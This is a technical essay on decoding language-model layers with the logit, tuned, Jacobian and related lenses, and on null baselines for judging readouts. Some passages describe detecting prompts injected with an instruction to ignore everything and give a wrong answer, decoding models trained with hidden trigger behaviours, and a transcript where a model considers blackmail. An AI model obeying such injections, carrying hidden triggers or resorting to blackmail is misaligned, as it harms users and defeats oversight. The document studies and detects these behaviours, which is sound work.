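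The constant also explains why tuning makes early readouts less confident. Suppose an activation's random logits have a spread of 4, which is enough to give one of 128,000 tokens a probability above 0.1. If a constant vector three times as long is added at right angles to the activation, normalisation shrinks the sum back to the standard length and reduces the activation's contribution by a factor of √(1 + 3²), or about 3.2. The spread of the random logits falls to about 1.3, and the token with the highest random logit would then have a probability of about 0.001. Common words whose logits the constant raises can easily have a higher probability than that.

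The tuned lens fixes the false confidence, but the top token is no more informative than before. At an underdetermined layer, the top token changes from "Garland" to "the". Both are spurious, but "the" is harder to spot because it fits almost anywhere in English text.

### Skipping to the answer

Further up the model, the activation has plenty of content, which the translator uses to predict the output. In the earlier question about Peru's currency, a middle layer may represent Peru strongly, but the final distribution gives most of its probability to "sol" and almost none to "Peru". Any probability the readout gives to "Peru" therefore increases the training loss. If a representation of Peru in this sort of question reliably leads to "sol", the best translator converts that representation into "sol", doing part of the computation that the model's remaining layers would do.

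The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives a similar explanation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested. A predictor fitted to the final layer learns which concepts the model will probably represent there, given those it represents at the current layer. It therefore picks up related concepts that only the later layers compute. Nanda treats the tuned lens as a linear regression from one residual-stream vector to another. The tuned lens is actually trained to match output distributions, but the argument works for both.

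In the Mars example, where the answer was "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, whereas the Jacobian lens first showed "color" and then "Mars". They interpret this as the tuned lens using early signals to predict what kind of token is coming, then returning the most likely token of that kind. It behaved the same way on other prompts, returning the next letter of a fluorescent protein's sequence, and whitespace for a poem and a face drawn in text characters. Intermediate concepts such as "Mars" and "nine" sometimes appeared in its readouts, but they ranked below predictions of the output. When the team scored all three lenses on intermediate concepts known in advance, the tuned lens came last.

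Unlike "Garland", "red" at layer 38 depends on the text and is the right answer, but the model may not have computed it by that layer. On an open model, we can test this by changing the planet. If the prompt describes Neptune and the same layer still decodes to "red" before the model answers "blue", the translator probably detected only that the answer would be a colour. If the readout changes to "blue", the layer must hold something that identifies the planet, although the translator may still have supplied the step from planet to colour.

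This matters most for claims about timing. The documentation for *Tuned Lens* describes the readout as "the best prediction that can be made" from a layer's representation. An answer therefore first appears at the layer where a trained translator can predict it, which may be well before the model itself has computed it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that concepts appeared earlier with tuning than with the logit lens. This could be because the tuned lens decodes the layer better or because it predicts what the model has yet to compute, and we can't tell which from this result alone.

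### Common words as guesses by the model

A more favourable explanation of the common words in early tuned-lens readouts is that the model really is guessing them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, by Akshat Gupta and colleagues, argues for this explanation and calls it "Guess-then-Refine".

The team gave four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) passages from English Wikipedia that were cut off at a random word. They decoded every layer with the released translators and sorted the top-ranked tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the output. About 80 per cent of these first-layer predictions had changed by the output, as had almost all of the first-layer predictions from outside the thousand most common tokens.

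Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers have little context and can't yet use the facts stored in the middle of the model, so the model does best by predicting frequent tokens first and revising later. In their view, the logit lens returns mostly rare tokens at these layers because it fails to decode the layers. They present three pieces of evidence that the common words aren't a product of the tuned lens's training.

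As a control, the team averaged the probability that the tuned lens gave each token at a layer and compared it with the average at the model's output. The two matched closely, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. The team correctly concludes that the tuned lens does not put extra probability on frequent tokens. But a decoder that ignored its input and always returned the average output distribution, p̄, would match perfectly, and it would rank the same common token first at every position. For example, if "the" averages 5 per cent at the output, the model may give it 60 per cent in some places and almost nothing in most. The constant decoder gives it 5 per cent everywhere, which can be enough to rank it first every time. The averages can therefore agree even when the top tokens come entirely from the lens's bias term, b_l.

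They also point out that frequent tokens dominate only in the early layers. Each layer's translator trains separately on the same loss, so they argue that if the loss favoured frequent tokens, those tokens should dominate at every layer. This rules out a bias that acts equally at all depths, but the learned constant wouldn't act equally. A translator falls back on p̄ only to the extent that the activation fails to predict the output, which happens mostly in early layers, so both explanations predict the pattern that the team observed.

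In the best and most direct of the three tests, the team retrained the translators after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in Pythia's early layers, so its own large share of the training signal doesn't explain its position. However, other common tokens could still have affected the result, because all tokens share the single vector b_l. "A", "of" and "and" still contributed in full to the loss, and if their rows in W_U share a component with the row for "the", a constant that raises their logits will also raise the logit for "the". To rule this out, the team would have had to reduce the weight of all the common tokens together.

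None of these tests addresses the learned-bias finding, because they all keep the constant b_l in the decoder. A better test would be to remove b_l and count the common words again. Gurnee and colleagues removed it and got something very close to the logit lens. If Pythia's translators behave the same way, removing b_l would bring back the rare tokens, showing that the common words came from the decoder. But their result is for a much newer Anthropic model, and the matrix may have a larger effect in these older models. The translators are public, so anyone can run this test.

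Some evidence suggests that the early readouts in these models are not purely constant. If the lens always returned the same token, it would match the output only as often as the model outputs that token. The ten most common tokens together make up about a third of Pythia's outputs, so one token alone is unlikely to account for the 20 per cent of first-layer picks that matched the output. More likely, the first layers have access to the current token and can predict "the" after "of". Belrose and colleagues also found that Pythia 12B's readouts became very confident at early layers once the model had read "It was the best of times", and a constant readout could not produce that change. The early common words are probably a mixture of simple predictions from the last word or two and a default that the translator learned, but the proportions are unknown.

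The default also affects a later result in the Guess-then-Refine study. When the model's output was a determiner, such as "the", that token first reached the top of the tuned-lens readout at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that function words need less computation. They may well be right, but a readout with "the" on top by default matches the output early whenever the output is "the", even if the model has computed nothing yet.

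Their evidence for the middle layers is stronger, because some of it doesn't depend on a lens. They took an activation from a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid answers at the top. The exception was Llama3-8B, where the readout included "neutral", which wasn't an option.

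### When to use the tuned lens

The tuned lens is the right choice for estimating the model's output from an intermediate layer. It was the best predictor of the output at every depth in tests by Gurnee and colleagues, although they are sceptical of its value for finding intermediate concepts. It suits questions such as how early an answer becomes predictable, or whether a system could stop at layer 20 to save computation.

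The tuned lens can also show when a prediction develops in an unusual way. Belrose and colleagues added an instruction to nine multiple-choice tasks telling Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They then used the lens to track how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across layers, and tried to detect the altered prompts from those changes. Detection was perfect or nearly so on five tasks. On one of these, the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, the detector ranked an altered prompt as more anomalous than a normal one essentially every time with the tuned lens, but only 61 per cent of the time with the logit lens. A simpler method, which measures how unusual the activation is at a single middle layer, was about as good overall, so detection didn't require decoding to words here.

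Translators also carry over well to fine-tuned versions of a model. Those trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as translators trained on Vicuna itself, with a penalty of at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

Some measurements hardly depend on the choice of lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses and found no significant change. For other tasks, the logit lens works better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used each lens to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which adding a vector would most change the output, and the tuned lens found the best layer for only one family of facts, geography. The added vector affects the output through the model's own W_U, with no translator in between, so the logit lens is closer to what the intervention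 does.

How much a single decoded token tells us depends on what kind of token it is. A common word at an early layer is weak evidence of anything until we know what b_l produces by itself. If the top token is the model's eventual answer, the layer probably contains enough information to predict that answer, but the model may not have reached it yet. A specific word that is neither common nor a plausible output is more interesting, because training the lens pushes such words down the list. If "Mars" still makes the top ten of a tuned-lens readout, it is worth checking with a decoder that doesn't penalise it. Its absence is very weak evidence that the model wasn't thinking of Mars.

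## Choosing a decoder: the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues calculate the Jacobian lens's matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to predict the output, so training doesn't push a word like "Mars" down its list. In their tests, the lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either older lens. It still returns some tokens that nobody can explain, and some of these probably result from how the matrix is constructed.

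### How the lens works

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. If δ is small enough, the shift at position t' is very nearly a matrix times δ:

change in h_L at t' ≈ K(t, t') δ

K(t, t') is a *Jacobian*, a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes as the j-th number of h_l changes. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

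J_l = average of K(t, t') over prompts, positions t, and positions t' from t onwards

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data. Each sequence needs one forward pass and one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream, although these can run in batches. Once the average is computed, each readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication. The public collection *jacobian lens* has ready-made matrices for some open models.

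The final vector is h_l plus the updates from later layers, so K(t, t) is the identity matrix plus the derivative of those updates. The logit lens keeps only the identity. The Jacobian lens also includes how later layers typically change a direction at the same position, and what attention carries to later positions. Neel Nanda uses the phrase "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to illustrate why the later positions matter. At "Jordan", the model may already have retrieved "basketball", which is unlikely as the next word but likely soon afterwards.

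The published code differs slightly from the formula. It sums over later positions instead of averaging, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their statistics are atypical (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). For sequences of equal length, the sum differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes.

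### Why an average derivative is not a prediction

Nanda objects that fitted predictors such as the tuned lens pick up what later layers usually compute. A derivative instead estimates what the model would become more likely to say if it represented a concept very slightly more strongly. Nanda argues that such a tiny increase cannot trigger the further processing that the concept normally would.

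The small size of the change is a persuasive explanation but an incomplete one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out the colour of Mars, a slightly stronger "Mars" should slightly strengthen "red", so the derivative on that one prompt includes the step from planet to colour. Averaging removes that step, because most passages about Mars don't call for its colour. Suppose the slope from Mars to "red" is 2 in one passage in a thousand and zero in the rest, while the slope from Mars to the word "Mars" is 0.1 in half of them. The averages are 0.002 and 0.05, so "Mars" gets 25 times the weight of "red". Gurnee and colleagues average for this reason, to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from how it is used in any one context.

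By the same reasoning, an association that holds in nearly every context should remain after averaging. If a representation of the Eiffel Tower almost always makes "Paris" more likely, the lens may return "Paris" before the model has retrieved it. The Jacobian lens can therefore still skip ahead, though it should do so less often than the tuned lens.

The two methods also treat the rest of the text differently. Suppose "red" comes entirely from an earlier position, where the model recognised Mars, and the current position encodes only that the answer is a colour. If Mars and requests for a colour tend to occur together in the training text, a predictor whose only input is the current activation will attribute part of "red" to the request. The derivative holds the earlier position fixed, so it attributes none of "red" to the request.

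As expected, the Jacobian lens predicts the output badly. In most layers of Sonnet 4.5, its readouts were further from the model's final distribution than even those of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, but it makes disagreement with the output even weaker evidence against a Jacobian-lens readout than against one from another lens.

### Three lenses on known intermediate concepts

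To compare the lenses, the team built six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. Each concept was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They decoded one chosen position in each prompt and counted a concept as recovered at k if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer. They computed the share of concepts recovered, called pass@k, for a range of k and summarised the curve as one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

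| Prompt set | Concept to find | Jacobian lens's margin over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The unstated link in a two-step factual question | Modest |
| Association | An idea that a passage evokes without naming | Modest |
| Multilingual | The English concept behind a prompt in another language | Substantial |
| Order of operations | An intermediate result in a calculation | Substantial |
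| Poetry | The planned rhyme word | Substantial |
| Typo | The correct spelling of a misspelled word | Substantial |

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens lowest. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The Jacobian lens's directions also had the largest effects on the output when the team removed or swapped them.

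These successes are very unlikely to be luck. With 25 layers and k = 10, a lens returns at most 250 different tokens, so a random list from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain the right one about 0.2 per cent of the time. But pass@k measures only how often the lens finds a word that should be there. A lens that returned "Mars" at one layer and nonsense at the other 24 would get full credit. Pass@k doesn't measure the share of top-ranked tokens that reflect content, which is what someone needs to judge whether a decoded token is real.

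Counting a hit at any layer also hides much of the difference between the lenses, because an intermediate concept often remains in the residual stream until the upper layers, where the logit lens can decode it too. This may be why the margin on multihop questions was modest. In the Mars example, the logit lens also returned "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, and missed only the earlier "color".

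Agreement between the lenses also varies by layer. In Sonnet 4.5, any two of the three lenses usually returned different top tokens below about layer 33 of 100. Between about layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian and logit lenses still seldom agreed, and in these layers the Jacobian lens most often found concepts that the logit lens missed. Their readouts converged from about layer 62 to 92. So if the logit lens doesn't also return a Jacobian-lens token, that is weak evidence against the token at layer 45 and somewhat stronger evidence at layer 80. These layer boundaries will differ in other models.

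On individual prompts, the contrast can be greater than the scores suggest. When Sonnet 4.5 read a face drawn in text characters or the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens returned a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens returned mostly noise until the final layers. But the team chose these prompts to illustrate the differences, so they don't show what is typical.

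The advantage can appear in very small models. *The Jacobian lens*, an online demonstration with the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, uses a French prompt about the season after summer. The Jacobian lens ranks "season" near the top in the middle layers, where the logit lens ranks it 999th or lower. The advantage does not appear everywhere. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful replication attempt on that older model.

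### Design choices that affect noise

The matrix depends on the layer where the derivatives end. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the model's last layer sometimes added noisy artifacts to the readouts, possibly because that layer specialises in adjusting the probabilities of the next token. Their default lens for Sonnet 4.5 therefore stops at the penultimate layer, which made it slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts. The other variants they compared performed similarly, including taking medians instead of means and leaving out the first few tokens.

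With only ten prompts, the lens already beat both older lenses, and using 1,000 brought modest further gains. If the errors from different prompts were independent, a hundred times as many prompts would reduce the average error tenfold, so the modest gains suggest that too small a sample is not the main remaining problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores don't count nonsense tokens and some individual Jacobians are so extreme that averages over them converge slowly.

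There is more disagreement about which pairs of positions to average. Nanda concludes from Anthropic's results that effects on later positions explain most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), Yan, Ding and colleagues tested same-position and later-position effects separately on Qwen3-8B. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known concept reached the top ten. Either kind of effect alone preserved most of the full lens's count, which averaged 18.7 per prompt. The average was 17.1 with only same-position effects and 15.0 with only later-position effects.

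The same team measured the strength of each pair of positions by the squared size of its Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Keeping only the strongest 20 per cent raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, which suggests that weak pairs mainly add noise. Keeping only 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5. At 20 per cent, the count rose from 40.1 to 48.4 on multilingual prompts but fell slightly on multihop questions, from 16.6 to 16.4. A higher count is an improvement only if the model really represents the concept at the additional places.

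### Readouts that resist interpretation

None of these choices removes every strange token. Gurnee and colleagues report that readouts in the workspace layers usually make sense, but that they cannot interpret the top tokens at some positions and layers. They offer three possible explanations: noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts with no single-token name, and real content that the reader fails to recognise. They have not determined how often each occurs.

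A concept without a single-token name can appear as a word fragment that looks like noise. On a transcript in which the model considers blackmail, the top tokens included "black" and "ext", presumably from "extortion". On a question that depended on photosynthesis, the lens's closest token was "phot". A reader who discarded fragments on sight would have missed the most important word in the blackmail transcript. Checking whether a fragment begins a longer word that fits the text is therefore worthwhile, although with enough fragments some will fit by chance.

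The team also leaves open whether the noise in roughly the first third of the model comes from the lens or from a lack of content there.

### How good the linear approximation is

The lens replaces many nonlinear layers with one matrix. Yan and colleagues analyse the resulting error by comparing the average Jacobian with the best straight-line predictor. Write h for the activation, μ for its average, and y = f(h) for the average final vector from that position onwards. The predictor that minimises the squared error has the slope:

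W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(h) describes how the coordinates of the activation vary together, and Cov(y, h) how they vary with the output. A result called Stein's lemma says that if h has a normal distribution, the average derivative of f equals W* exactly.

This only appears to contradict Nanda's distinction between derivatives and predictions. The proof treats the final vector as a function of one activation, but that vector also depends on the activations at other positions. The f in the theorem averages over whatever usually accompanies h, whereas the Jacobian lens holds the rest of the context fixed. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar warning about using Stein's lemma to justify their template lens, because the output depends on more than the activation being read.

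*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption of normality because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Without normality, the average derivative can differ greatly from the slope of the best straight line. Suppose a feature always has strength 0 (absent) or 10 (fully present), and later layers respond with an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 5 and is flat at both ends. The best straight line has a slope of 0.5, but the average derivative is zero because the feature's strength never falls on the steep part of the curve. The lens would miss this feature however much it mattered to the output, and unrelated tokens would fill the top of the list.

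Yan and colleagues separate the error into two parts. One comes from the curvature of f and would remain even with the best slope. The other is the difference between the average Jacobian and W*, which vanishes if h is normally distributed. With the correct constant included, the average squared error of a linear readout is:

error from curvature + average of |(W* − J_l)(h − μ)|²

The paper instead adds the squared size of the matrix W* − J_l directly. This ignores how much the activations vary, so the total only roughly measures the error. On Qwen3-8B, both parts shrank as the decoded layer approached the output. This is evidence that the lens approximates early layers poorly, but it doesn't establish that those layers contain anything to read, because a poor approximation would produce noise whether or not they did.

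### Tokens that the matrix favours

An averaged matrix can also favour particular tokens. Ostrow and colleagues analyse J_l through its singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of separate channels. Channel i detects an input direction v_i, multiplies its strength by σ_i, and writes the result along an output direction u_i. Before normalisation, the logit of token q, whose row in W_U is w_q, is:

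sum over channels of σ_i (w_q · u_i)(v_i · h)

They show that a direction gets a large σ when small changes along it have strong effects that are consistent across later positions and across texts. On four open models, the leading directions of the Jacobian lens scored higher than random directions on all three properties. The lens therefore favours lasting content, such as a document's topic, and suppresses content that changes from word to word, such as the type of word expected next, so the absence of such changing content from a readout is weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

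A direction can have a large σ even when little of the activation lies along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a favoured direction can explain arbitrarily little of the activations' variance. Suppose the first channel has a σ of 10 and the others have a σ of 1. Even if the activation has only a modest component along v_1, the result points mostly along u_1 or directly opposite to it. Very different activations would then decode to one of the same two lists of tokens. This case is extreme, but it resembles the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, where the lens's directions for different tokens lie in a small subspace.

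Petrowitsch and colleagues saw the same unrelated tokens come up repeatedly. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. They then decoded the main directions in which training had changed each layer's weights. Across layers, the best whale-related word had a median rank of 48 with the logit lens and 7 with the Jacobian lens. When they combined the layers into one list, however, the Jacobian lens worsened the word's rank from 28 to 43, because it also raised the same irrelevant tokens at many layers. Its combined list began with "s", "t", "a" and "for". Across their experiments, the Jacobian lens improved the median rank in 10 of 12 settings but rarely improved the combined rank.

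Decoding activations adds another source of recurring tokens. A derivative describes a change, so the natural approximation near the average activation is:

f(h) ≈ f(μ) + J_l (h − μ)

The lens instead multiplies the whole activation h by J_l, which gives J_l (h − μ) + J_l μ. The second term is the same for every text and position, so it acts as one more background component.

Subtracting one activation from another cancels this term. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) decoded the differences between paired prompts, one of which induced a kind of uncertainty without naming it. The direction for ambiguity gave "ambiguous" and "ambiguity", and the direction for conflicting evidence gave "controversial" and "contentious". These readouts reflect only what differed within each pair. A similar comparison with a closely matched prompt can show whether a suspicious token depends on the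 content in question.

### Changing the backward pass

The R-lens, a variant released in August 2026, is meant to reduce noise in early layers. Calculating a Jacobian means working backwards from the output through every later layer, and the R-lens developers suspected that errors build up along the way. They kept the formula and the averaging but changed three steps of the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

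One rule concerns normalisation. RMSNorm divides a vector x by its root-mean-square size r. Leaving aside the learned gain, its true derivative is:

(1/r)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The subtracted term removes any change along x itself, since lengthening a vector has no effect after normalisation. If an activation consists mostly of "Mars", the derivative therefore shows almost no effect from adding more "Mars". The R-lens treats r as a constant, which leaves I/r and keeps that direction.

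Another rule applies to SiLU, the curved function that many models use inside their layers. SiLU multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −2, the output is −0.238 and the slope is −0.09. The R-lens replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.119.

The remaining rule covers places where the model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each signal by the product's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 24. The R-lens halves each signal's contribution, which restores the total to 12. All three rules replace the effect of a small change with something closer to a share of the actual output, so the R-lens is no longer an average of true derivatives.

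The R-lens's developers compared it with the Jacobian lens on five kinds of prompt, measuring how often a known concept reached the top ten at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models but did better on all the others, and the gap grew with model size. For the token "sushi" in a question about the capital of sushi's country of origin, the R-lens returned "Japan" at layer 2, and the Jacobian lens at layer 14. For "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

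Jacobian-lens readouts from early layers contained many tokens with no apparent meaning or connection to the prompt, such as "euw", "tav", "zinho" and rows of asterisks. The R-lens returned far fewer. The developers conclude that the early layers hold readable content and that the Jacobian lens fails to recover it. The "Italy" and "Japan" examples support this for facts closely tied to the current word, as does the finding that removing R-lens directions usually harmed the model's answers more than removing Jacobian-lens directions.

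The reduction in nonsense is weaker evidence by itself. Many of the early R-lens readouts are closely related to the current token, such as "fifth" after "fourth". A decoder can also make its output look more coherent without reading anything, as the tuned lens did with shuffled weights. The recipe also varies between models. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the release for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses an extra setting that performed best in a series of trials. If those trials used the evaluation prompts, the scores for that model are probably a little too high.

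The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey uses a similar backward pass and adds a filter. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the procedure sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight resulting matrices using fitted weights. The weights are fitted so that the lens returns the right intermediate concept on labelled tasks, which gives clusters with incoherent readouts small or negative weights. This reintroduces a training target, so there is some risk that the decoder will favour the kinds of words it was fitted to return. But with only eight fitted weights per layer, it has far less capacity to do this than a tuned lens, which has millions of fitted entries.

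In the whale experiment, the J++ lens put a whale-related word first in the combined list, with a median rank of 2.5 across layers. In all 12 settings, it ranked the target higher than the logit lens did, and in 11 it placed the target in the top ten. However, background tokens such as "the", "for", "s" and "t" still filled the other nine places in the whale list. The results were mixed when the team decoded differences in activations instead of weights. The J++ lens improved the whale word's rank from 131 to 2, but for a model trained to comply with harmful requests, the best refusal-related word ranked 1,540th with the logit lens and 3,731st with the J++ lens.

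## Measuring what a decoder returns when there is nothing to read

Background tokens such as "the" and "for" are easy to dismiss in a list about whales, but a lens can also favour a specific word that looks like a discovery. To check for this, we can run the decoder where we know the content in question is absent. Its output there is the *null baseline*, and a decoded token is evidence of content only if it exceeds this baseline.

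### How probing researchers met the problem

If a probing classifier predicts each word's part of speech accurately, the activations may encode grammar, or the probe may only have learned the task from its labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout. Grammar is no help with this *control task*. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined:

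selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one does nearly as well when the labels are meaningless. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real task only to 97.2 and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

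The correction can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the current word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise. Lenses have a similar problem, because a layer that gives more hits than another may just give more hits of every kind.

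A control also has to be a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives each word a fixed random tag, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for the control is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests pointed the opposite way.

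A better control targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the Llama 3.1 8B probes beat it by an average of 0.284, and the probes for Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.263.

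Even if a probe beats a control, the model may not use what the probe found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as verb tense, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

### Why uniform chance is too lenient for a lens

The logit and Jacobian lenses have no labels to memorise, but they do have built-in preferences. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out the Jacobian lens's ranking in a form that makes this clear. Each token w has a fixed direction d_l(w) at layer l, and its score is:

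score of w = d_l(w) · h_l / r

The scale r is the same for every token. Each token's direction is the same for every text, so tokens whose directions are long or align with the background components repeatedly rank highest.

An experiment in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) shows how far these preferences can exceed chance. Ni and Zou asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", in which Spain is the unstated link. Scripted agents then unanimously gave a wrong answer. Ni and Zou used lenses to test whether a model that went along with the agents still represented the original link, and counted a hit when the link was among the top 100 tokens.

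The top 100 tokens are only 0.04 to 0.08 per cent of these models' vocabularies, so a randomly chosen token would hit less than once in a thousand readouts. But in development data for Qwen3.5-4B, an unrelated link of the same type, such as another country, hit 2 to 5 per cent of the time, at least 25 times the uniform rate. Names with several words have several chances to hit, which explains a little of the difference. Most of it probably arises because a question about capitals makes countries in general more likely.

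Ni and Zou therefore subtracted the control's hit rate from the real one. Among agents that gave in, this left the Jacobian lens with a rate of 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.03, which they call negligible, although it would have looked impressive compared with uniform chance.

### Random directions

For a lens, the null test that needs the least compute is decoding a random vector of the same length in place of the activation. Decoding a few thousand such vectors shows which tokens rank highest without any input and how confident the readouts look. This detects causes of spurious readouts in the decoder itself, such as long rows in W_U, constant scores in the output layer and output directions that J_l favours. It also replaces the theoretical threshold for the spread of the logits, 4.85, with one measured on the actual model.

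Matching the vector's length makes no difference to the logit or Jacobian lens, because normalisation removes differences in length. It does matter for the tuned lens, which adds its constant b_l before normalising. If the vector were ten times too long, the constant would barely affect the readout, which would hide the decoder's main bias.

Uniformly random vectors are too weak a baseline because they lack the background components that real activations share. A stricter baseline uses random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the layer's real activations. Another option is to apply one random rotation to all the activations at a layer, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends as a null test that takes little compute. The rotation preserves the activations' lengths and their similarities to one another, but destroys their relationship to the vocabulary.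 If the decoded lists look just as coherent after the rotation, their coherence comes from the decoder.

### Shuffled positions and prompts

A shuffled baseline uses real activations from unrelated prompts. To test a readout of "Peru" at layer 12, we decode layer 12 on many such prompts and count how often "Peru" appears. These activations keep all their background components, so the baseline also detects tokens that the layer promotes on every text. Ideally, the position in the prompt stays the same, because the first few tokens have atypical activations.

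An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why this comparison is needed. They asked a model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things at once. When both were simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, the second appeared in the top ten at 46 per cent of the tokens where the first did. The rate was 53 per cent when the team shuffled the data by measuring the second concept on a different prompt, so the overlap was no more than chance and doesn't show that the two tend to occur together. When one of the tasks was an arithmetic problem, the overlap was 9 per cent against a shuffled rate of 29 per cent, so the two did tend to exclude each other.

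A shuffled baseline would make some published claims easier to assess. *The Latin Substrate* counts how often the logit lens's top token is a romanised piece of a word, with a probability above 0.1, while the model is writing in another script. The rate was higher for transliteration than earlier work had found for translation and other tasks. Scoring each readout against the pieces of a different word from the same list would show how often short pieces such as "ka" match by accident, which that comparison doesn't measure.

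### Matched prompts without the concept

A matched prompt differs from the original only in the concept being tested, whereas a shuffled prompt differs in almost every way. Comparing against a matched prompt therefore also removes tokens that the topic or sentence structure would produce anyway. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). At intermediate layers, the logit lens returned generic words such as "not", "made" and "more" for both prompts. Subtracting one activation from the other before decoding cancelled the generic words, and the top tokens then included "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". Food words were legible from layer 8.

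The prompts have to match closely. Tuomi contrasted reading a novel with watching a lecture, and at layer 20 the difference decoded to words such as "literary" and "lectures". When one prompt ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", suffixes such as "ers" and "ly" dominated the readout, and the real contrast appeared only near the output. Changing "The" to "the" at the start of one of the hot-dog prompts dropped the best food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12. Tuomi recommends starting both prompts with the same few words and using the same token at the position being decoded.

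A model's next-token prediction can also hide what the model has stored. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", so the prediction cancels when the two are compared. The lens then returns place words from late layers for the first prompt and money words for the second. One token later, the predictions differ, and the lens returns cities and currencies instead.

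Subtraction always produces a ranked list, even when the pair has no relevant difference. Two prompts that differed only in the capital letter gave "NEY" and "ENE". Pairs like this are a useful null for the method because they show what an irrelevant difference looks like after decoding. The exact words are also weak evidence, since the same distinction produced top-ten lists with an average overlap of 0.08 in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

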